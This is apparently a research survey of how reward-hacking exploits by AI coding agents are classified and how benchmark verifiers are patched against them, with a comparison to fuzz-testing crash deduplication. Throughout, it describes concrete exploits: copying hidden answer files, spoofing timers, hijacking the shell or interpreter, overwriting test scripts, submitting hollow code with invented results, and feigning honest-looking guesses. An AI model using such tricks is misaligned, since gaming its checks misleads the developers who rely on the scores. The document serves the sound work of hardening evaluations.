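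A tester should therefore measure production rates on the policy that will be trained, and again during training. Lyu and colleagues used 4,000 samples per policy and problem set, about 5 percent of the answers in a full run. If a pattern never appears in 4,000 samples, its exposure is at most about 0.19 with 95 percent confidence, but that limit applies only to the policy at the time of sampling.

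## Exploit categories and patches for coding agents

Lyu and colleagues' 14 categories all describe pieces of text, but a coding agent can also edit tests, replace programs or find a file of answers. In 2026, several research groups sorted such exploits into categories. A category label works as a behavior descriptor, since runs with the same label count as the same kind of exploit. Another way to compare two exploits, without using labels, is to check whether a single patch would stop both.

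### Five sets of categories

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) defines its labels before any agent acts. The researchers added a simulated file system to text-based games and planted four opportunities to cheat: a file with the solution, a bug in the game's code, a file with the opponent's instructions, and a file whose contents the opponent will see. A program flags a cheat when the agent uses one of them. These categories divide exploits by target. The labels are reliable, but an exploit that nobody planted gets no label. The label "logical bug" covers several flaws, because the researchers tailored the bug to each of the five games that have one.

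Models differed in which of the four exploit opportunities they took, and a single label for all four would hide those differences. Grok 4.1 Fast read the hidden solution in 56 percent of its trials but never edited the opponent's file, while GLM-5.1 read the opponent's instructions in 60 percent of its trials and the hidden solution in 10 percent.

In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) also began with the categories. Their dataset, TRACE, has 54 of them in ten groups, ranging from changing a test to flooding the code with comments. They gave the list to Claude Opus 4.5 and had it write realistic conversations in which a coding agent cheats. Three software engineers then reviewed and labelled the conversations and accepted about 81 percent of them. The engineers' agreement on the type of exploit had a Cohen's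 kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

TRACE's categories mix targets with techniques, and about 39 percent of its examples have several labels. The most common overlap is between modifying tests and tailoring code to specific test cases. The final dataset has 268 conversations with an exploit, or about five per category. It shows that people can recognize these categories in examples written to fit them, but not how often agents use each exploit or whether the list is complete.

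Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, labelled real runs from their logs. He gave 13 models multi-step data tasks that had shortcuts available, and used six categories based mainly on technique:

- leakage, or taking answers from information outside the task
- tampering with the code or state that determines the score
- sequence manipulation, or faking a required earlier step
- proxy gaming, such as a minimal output that satisfies a shallow format check
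- special-casing the visible checks
- disrupting the evaluation

Fixed rules assign the labels. For example, reading any file in a folder of grading data counts as leakage. A run can have several labels, and a precedence rule picks the primary one. Thaman checked 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs by hand. He disagreed with three of the flags and found no missed exploits, although a sample of 50 could contain none even if 5 percent of all unflagged runs had exploits. An error of that size would be large relative to the measured exploit rates, which were at most 13.9 percent for any model.

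*Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) uses 11 overlapping categories to classify the 3,632 cheating runs that Zeng and colleagues also report. Some categories describe a technique and others a result. One, "deceptive rationalization", depends on how the agent presents its work, so an agent that did the same thing without comment would not get this label.

*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) groups examples from eleven public datasets, including TRACE, into six categories. It assigns the categories using each source's existing labels and descriptions, merging TRACE's 54 categories into the new scheme. Quan and colleagues say the categories describe the type and target of a behavior, but one category, deception, also involves intent. The categories also differ greatly in size, with 2,261 examples of style gaming and only 43 of environment exploitation among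 the 5,021 in the main detection test.

| Dataset | Categories | Main basis | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hack-Verifiable Environments | 4 | Target | Planted in advance and flagged by a program |
| TRACE | 54 | Technique and target | Written to fit the list, then checked by engineers |
| Reward Hacking Benchmark | 6 | Technique | Rules applied to logs |
| Terminal Wrench | 11 | Technique, result and presentation | Assigned to finished runs by the researchers |
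| RH-Detect | 6 | Type, target and intent | Translated from other datasets |

### Three exploits in five schemes

Three exploits show how much the schemes differ. In one, an agent finds a file of precomputed answers and copies them. In the second, an agent makes a timer report a false time, so a slow program looks fast. In the third, an agent has to train a model and report its accuracy, but reads the checking program, invents plausible figures and submits an empty model file.

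Thaman observed and labelled the copied answers and the invented results. The other entries in this table are inferred from the published definitions:

| Scheme | Copied answers | False timer | Invented results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hack-Verifiable Environments | Hidden solution | No category | No category |
| TRACE | Information leakage | Runtime manipulation | Degenerate implementation |
| Reward Hacking Benchmark | Leakage | Tampering | Sequence manipulation |
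| Terminal Wrench | Structural extraction | Metric spoofing, binary hijacking | Hollow implementation, output spoofing, structural extraction |
| RH-Detect | Evaluation gaming | Evaluation gaming | Evaluation gaming |

RH-Detect puts all three in one category, although its subcategories separate the answer file from the timer. Terminal Wrench gives the run with invented results three labels, so a tester who counted labels would count that exploit three times.

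Labels based on intent can also put exploits of the same flaw in different categories. One of Quan and colleagues' examples of deception is an agent that reads the answer to a word game from a file, then makes a series of plausible guesses to look honest. An agent that submits the same answer immediately would fall under evaluation gaming. Removing the file would stop both. When Thaman removed it in his version of the exploit, the same agent solved the task honestly.

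### What "hollow implementation" covers

The largest category in Terminal Wrench is hollow implementation, with 2,243 of the 3,632 runs (62 percent). It covers any solution that passes the tests but contains no real logic. Runs have 1.8 labels on average, so many of these probably have a more specific label too, but the hollow implementation label alone does not show which weakness in the verifier the agent exploited.

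Zeng and colleagues describe several exploits from the same audit that seem to fit the label. One agent had to change when a service starts. It added the required setting as a comment, which has no effect, but the verifier searched only for the text. That verifier needs to read settings as the computer does. Another agent had to write a script that diagnoses disks, but the script ignored the diagnostic data and based its report on file names such as "healthy" and "failing". Its verifier needs disks with uninformative names.

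A MAP-Elites archive with one cell per label would keep only one of these 2,243 runs. Bercovich and colleagues stress that the exploits are specific to each task, not to a shared evaluation program, so the discarded runs could include hundreds of exploits that each need a separate patch.

### Different counts of hackable tasks

Three papers report on the same 3,632 runs but give different numbers of hackable tasks:

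| Paper | Tasks | Hackable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Wrench (April), without duplicates | 1,860 | 331 | 17.8% |
| Terminal Wrench (April), with duplicates | 1,968 | 348 | 17.7% |
| Hacker-Fixer Loops (June) | 1,968 | 323 | 16.4% |
| Zeng and colleagues (October) | 1,860 | 409 | 22.0% |

The totals differ because some source benchmarks share tasks, creating 108 duplicates. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* removes duplicates from the hackable tasks but not from the total. Dividing its 323 hackable tasks by 1,860 gives 17.4 percent, close to the April figure.

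The October increase is harder to explain. The number of hackable tasks stayed at 238 in SETA, a large collection of automatically generated tasks, but rose from 85 to 171 in the other benchmarks. In Terminal Bench 2.0, one of those benchmarks, it rose from 13 to 47 of 89 tasks. More attacks cannot explain the increase, because both papers report 3,632 exploits among 4,848 runs that passed. The researchers probably changed how they counted tasks. The hackable share is therefore between 17 and 22 percent, and the higher figure is not evidence that the benchmarks became easier to exploit.

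### Two exploits, one patch

Software testers have a similar problem when thousands of inputs crash a program and they want to know how many bugs are responsible. *FuzzerAid* (2022) uses the common rule that two crashes have the same cause if the same minimal patch stops both. By this rule, two reward exploits are the same if one minimal patch makes the reward function reject both. The patched function must also still accept honest work, since a patch that rejected everything would make all exploits count as the same.

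The invented cleaning robot earns a point whenever an item of dirt leaves its camera's view. Here is how four possible patches would affect its exploits if the designer applied each patch alone:

| Exploit | Detect a covered lens | Use a ceiling camera | Reward each item only once | Reward only items in the bin, once each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covering the lens | Stopped | Stopped | Works | Stopped |
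| Facing the wall | Works | Stopped | Works | Stopped |
| Sweeping under the rug | Works | Works | Works | Stopped |
| Tipping out the bin | Works | Works | Stopped | Stopped |

Each row can serve as a behavior descriptor with one axis per patch. The first three patches give each of the four exploits a different descriptor. The last patch stops every exploit, so a designer who considered only that patch would count all four as one exploit.

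Two exploits can each match a third without matching each other, as can also happen with a language-model judge's verdicts on novelty. For example, one patch might stop exploits A and B, and another might stop B and C, while no patch stops both A and C. Comparing whole rows avoids this problem, but the result still depends on which patches the tester includes.

### The hacker-fixer loop

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* describes an automatic search that uses patches instead of a descriptor to find new exploits. Three language-model agents take turns:

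1. A hacker has up to three attempts to earn full reward without doing the task. If all three fail, the loop ends.
2. A fixer changes the verifier to reject the successful exploit.
3. A solver tries to do the task honestly. If it passes, the patch stays. If it fails, the program discards the patch and the fixer tries again.

The loop runs for up to ten rounds. In most rounds, the hacker can read the verifier's code, and fixers working on different tasks can share patches.

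After each patch, the old exploit no longer earns a reward, so the hacker has to find one that the patch does not stop. But the patch for the new exploit might also stop the old one. To show that the two exploits need separate patches, a tester would have to try each patch alone against both.

The researchers motivate the loop with the SETA task of setting up a virtual display with three resolutions. Agents passed it using fake, empty packages, a process that only looked like the display server, and a fake binary that replaced the program that lists the resolutions and printed the expected text. The main text describes the three exploits differently, as a fake program, overwritten test files and hardcoded output.

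The June paper states that patching any one of these exploits leaves the others open, whereas Zeng and colleagues later wrote only that it may leave them open. The exploits might not be fully independent, because if the empty packages include a fake version of the program that lists resolutions, checking that this program is genuine could stop two at once. A broader patch, in which the verifier uses its own trusted tools to take a screenshot at each resolution, would probably stop all three.

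### KernelBench and Terminal Bench

In KernelBench, agents write faster programs for graphics processors. The researchers ran the loop on its 100 simplest tasks, with Gemini 3 Flash as both hacker and fixer. They then tested the verifier with attacks by the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro, 133 based on 15 publicly known exploits and 49 made without hints.

The final verifier blocked every attack, but at first it also blocked every honest solution. One of its defenses had disabled the standard way of submitting a custom program. The loop missed this because, to save time, the researchers had replaced the solver with a fixed reference solution that never used that method. They then had the fixer relax two overly strict defenses. The table shows the share of each type of submission that succeeded:

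| Verifier | Known exploits | Attacks without hints | Honest solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 76% | 98% |
| Round 5, unmodified | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Round 5, relaxed | 41% | 61% | 98% |
| Final, unmodified | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Final, relaxed | 0% | 0% | 98% |

At round 5, most of the verifier's apparent protection came from rejecting everything. By the final round, it could accept honest work and still stop the attacks. The relaxed final verifier also stopped all attacks by Claude Opus 4.7, which had succeeded 61 percent of the time without hints.

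The improvement was smaller on 77 Terminal Bench tasks, where a language model acted as the solver. Attacks without hints fell from 39 to 17 percent, and attacks based on eight known exploits fell from 50 to 39 percent. The verifiers also accepted only 65 percent of honest solutions, down from 76 percent.

### Broad and narrow patches

The eight known exploits for Terminal Bench all interfere with the machine that later runs the tests. For example, one replaces the command shell, another replaces the Python interpreter, and a third leaves a program running in the background to overwrite the test script. After the loop, each exploit's success rate fell by 2 to 15 percentage points, but the least successful still worked 15 percent of the time.

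Zeng and colleagues moved grading to a separate, clean environment that receives only the agent's output, then gave attackers descriptions of the same eight exploits on 102 Terminal Bench tasks. The separation alone lowered Claude Opus 5's success rate with the descriptions from 95.4 to 18.3 percent, and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 88.2 to 3.9 percent. When the researchers used up to 15 rounds of patches instead of the separation, Opus 5 still succeeded 82.0 percent of the time.

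Most of these exploits count as one under the same-patch criterion, because they all depend on the agent and the tests sharing a machine. If the flaw is patched narrowly, it counts as eight. The Terminal Wrench label "binary hijacking" would also group several of these exploits, so here a broad category matches the necessary fix more closely than a list of specific techniques does. However, running the agent and the tests on separate machines left most other flaws open, and Opus 5 still succeeded almost every time when it could read the verifier's code.

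A broad patch can also lead a tester to group exploits that should be kept separate. On KernelBench, one agent made the timer return zero, while another slowed down the reference program that its own program had to beat. Both exploits produce a false speedup and would count as metric spoofing. An integrity check on the timer would stop only the first, and protecting the reference program would stop only the second. Moving the timer and the reference program out of the agent's reach would stop both, but a developer who considered only that patch would miss that an environment could have one weakness without the other.

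Requiring patches to be minimal helps, but it isn't always clear what minimal means. In another of Zeng and colleagues' tasks, the hacker disabled the library function that compared results. The fixer wrote a new comparison function, the hacker overwrote it, and the fixer put the comparison directly into the tests. Each patch was small, and the two exploits count as different because the second worked despite the first patch. Yet both worked because the submitted code ran in the same process as the checks and could alter them. Running the submitted code in a separate process would probably have stopped both.

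Testing a patch against honest solutions can show that it is too broad, but only if testers have enough of them. In one task, a patch accepted all 11 saved honest solutions but rejected a new one, because the patch excluded a file that none of the 11 had needed. When Zeng and colleagues removed their checks on patches, Opus 5's success rate as an attacker that could read the code fell by less than 6 percentage points, but its success rate as an honest solver fell from 91.2 to 71.2 percent.

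Some exploits have no patch. One Terminal Bench task requires an agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it. Inside the test environment, the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion, so no change to the verifier can separate honest work from cheating. The same-patch criterion cannot classify this exploit unless the developer redesigns the environment.

### The order of patches

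The number of exploits a designer counts can depend on the order of the patches. Suppose the cleaning robot's designer first adds a sensor that detects a covered lens, then replaces the robot's camera with a ceiling camera. The sensor blocks the exploit of covering the lens and the ceiling camera blocks the exploit of facing the wall, so the designer counts two exploits. If the designer installs the ceiling camera first, it blocks both and leaves nothing for the sensor to block, so the designer counts one.

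Something similar probably happened in a KernelBench task that Zeng and colleagues describe. The hacker first overwrote the saved correct answers with zeros and submitted zeros, so the fixer changed the task to accept only the solution file from the agent. The hacker then read the saved answers and copied them, so the fixer ran the agent's program before the correct answers existed. That second patch would probably have stopped the overwriting too, since there would have been nothing to overwrite. If the hacker had copied the answers first, the loop might have recorded one exploit instead of two.

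Two later exploits in the same task are separate because neither one's patch stops the other. The hacker first returned correct results during the correctness check but zeros, which take little computation, during timing. The fixer responded by checking every timed result. The hacker then computed the correct result once and reused it, which passed the new check because every timed run had the same input. The fixer then supplied a new input for each run, a change that would not have exposed the zeros on its own.

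Testing each patch alone would remove the effect of order. The researchers in the June KernelBench study already did most of what this requires. They saved the submitted programs and rescored them with each version of the verifier, which is valid because the attackers never saw the verifier or its verdicts. They identified six layers of defense in the final verifier, so testing each layer alone on the 133 known-exploit attacks would take 798 evaluations and produce a table like the one for the cleaning robot.

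Such a table would still record results only for the exact submissions tested. A patch might stop one version of an exploit but allow a trivial variation, as in the task with the comparison functions. A tester could reduce this problem by giving the attacker a few attempts to adapt each exploit to each patch before recording the exploit as stopped.

### Counting bugs from crashes

Security researchers have been comparing descriptors with patches for longer. Fuzz testing runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to find the ones that crash it. Many crashes have the same cause, so testers use automatic rules to remove duplicates. A coverage rule compares which parts of the code each input reached. Another rule compares stack hashes, which are fingerprints of the chain of function calls that led to each crash.

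*Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) compared both rules with actual patches. One program had 57,142 crashing inputs that were unique by coverage, but nine patches fixed them all. One bug could account for about 500 crashes that looked unique by coverage, or about 46 different stack hashes. Stack hashes therefore split bugs into fewer groups than coverage did, but they also merged different bugs, because about 16 percent of the hashes for one bug also matched crashes from another.

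Hashing crashes in more detail reduces the risk of grouping different bugs together but increases the risk of counting one bug several times. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018) describes a coarse "major" hash, which uses only function names and is more likely to group dissimilar crashes, and a fine "minor" hash, which adds line numbers and covers the whole chain of calls. In *Igor*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues conclude that coverage profiles and stack hashes both inflate the number of bugs and group unrelated ones together.

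These results are a warning for anyone who counts exploits by category or descriptor. Counting by patch gave a much smaller and more useful total, but testers could do this only after somebody had understood and fixed the bugs. *FuzzerAid* uses developers' patches to check its automatic groups, and labels crashes that match no known bug as unknown. Someone testing rewards could similarly use an easily computed descriptor to guide the search and patches to check the final groups.

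*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies fuzz testing to verifiers. Ray built deliberately flawed verifiers for math answers, tool calls and small programs, then generated wrong answers to see which ones they accepted. The flawed verifiers accepted 83 percent of the wrong answers for math, 87 percent for tool calls and 56 percent for programs, while strict versions accepted none. An answer that the flawed verifier accepts and the strict one rejects is a likely exploit. But replacing the whole verifier is a very broad patch that can fix several flaws at once, so this comparison cannot show how many different flaws there are.

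Ray also added the stricter checks one at a time. Because he had put the bugs in himself, we can compare the number of checks that made a difference with the number of bug types he lists:

| Verifier | Types of bug | Checks added | Checks that reduced wrong acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math answers | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Tool calls | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Small programs | 3 | 4 | 2 |

Counting types of bug by the checks that fixed them would merge some types in the math and program verifiers and split one in the tool-call verifier. Requiring a clearly marked final answer fixed two types of bug in the math verifier, which had accepted any number in the text as well as unmarked answers. Ray lists the tool-call verifier's failure to check anything beyond the required fields as one type of bug, but fixed it with separate checks for the tool's name and its arguments.

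The order in which Ray added the checks also affected these counts. For small programs, requiring the function to return the right value reduced wrong acceptances from 55 to 26 out of 100, and hidden tests then reduced them to zero. Later checks for the function's name and for programs that never finish therefore had no wrong acceptances left to remove. This does not show that the name check is useless, because a function with the wrong name would probably fail the hidden tests anyway, and the name check might have accounted for some of the reduction if Ray had added it earlier.
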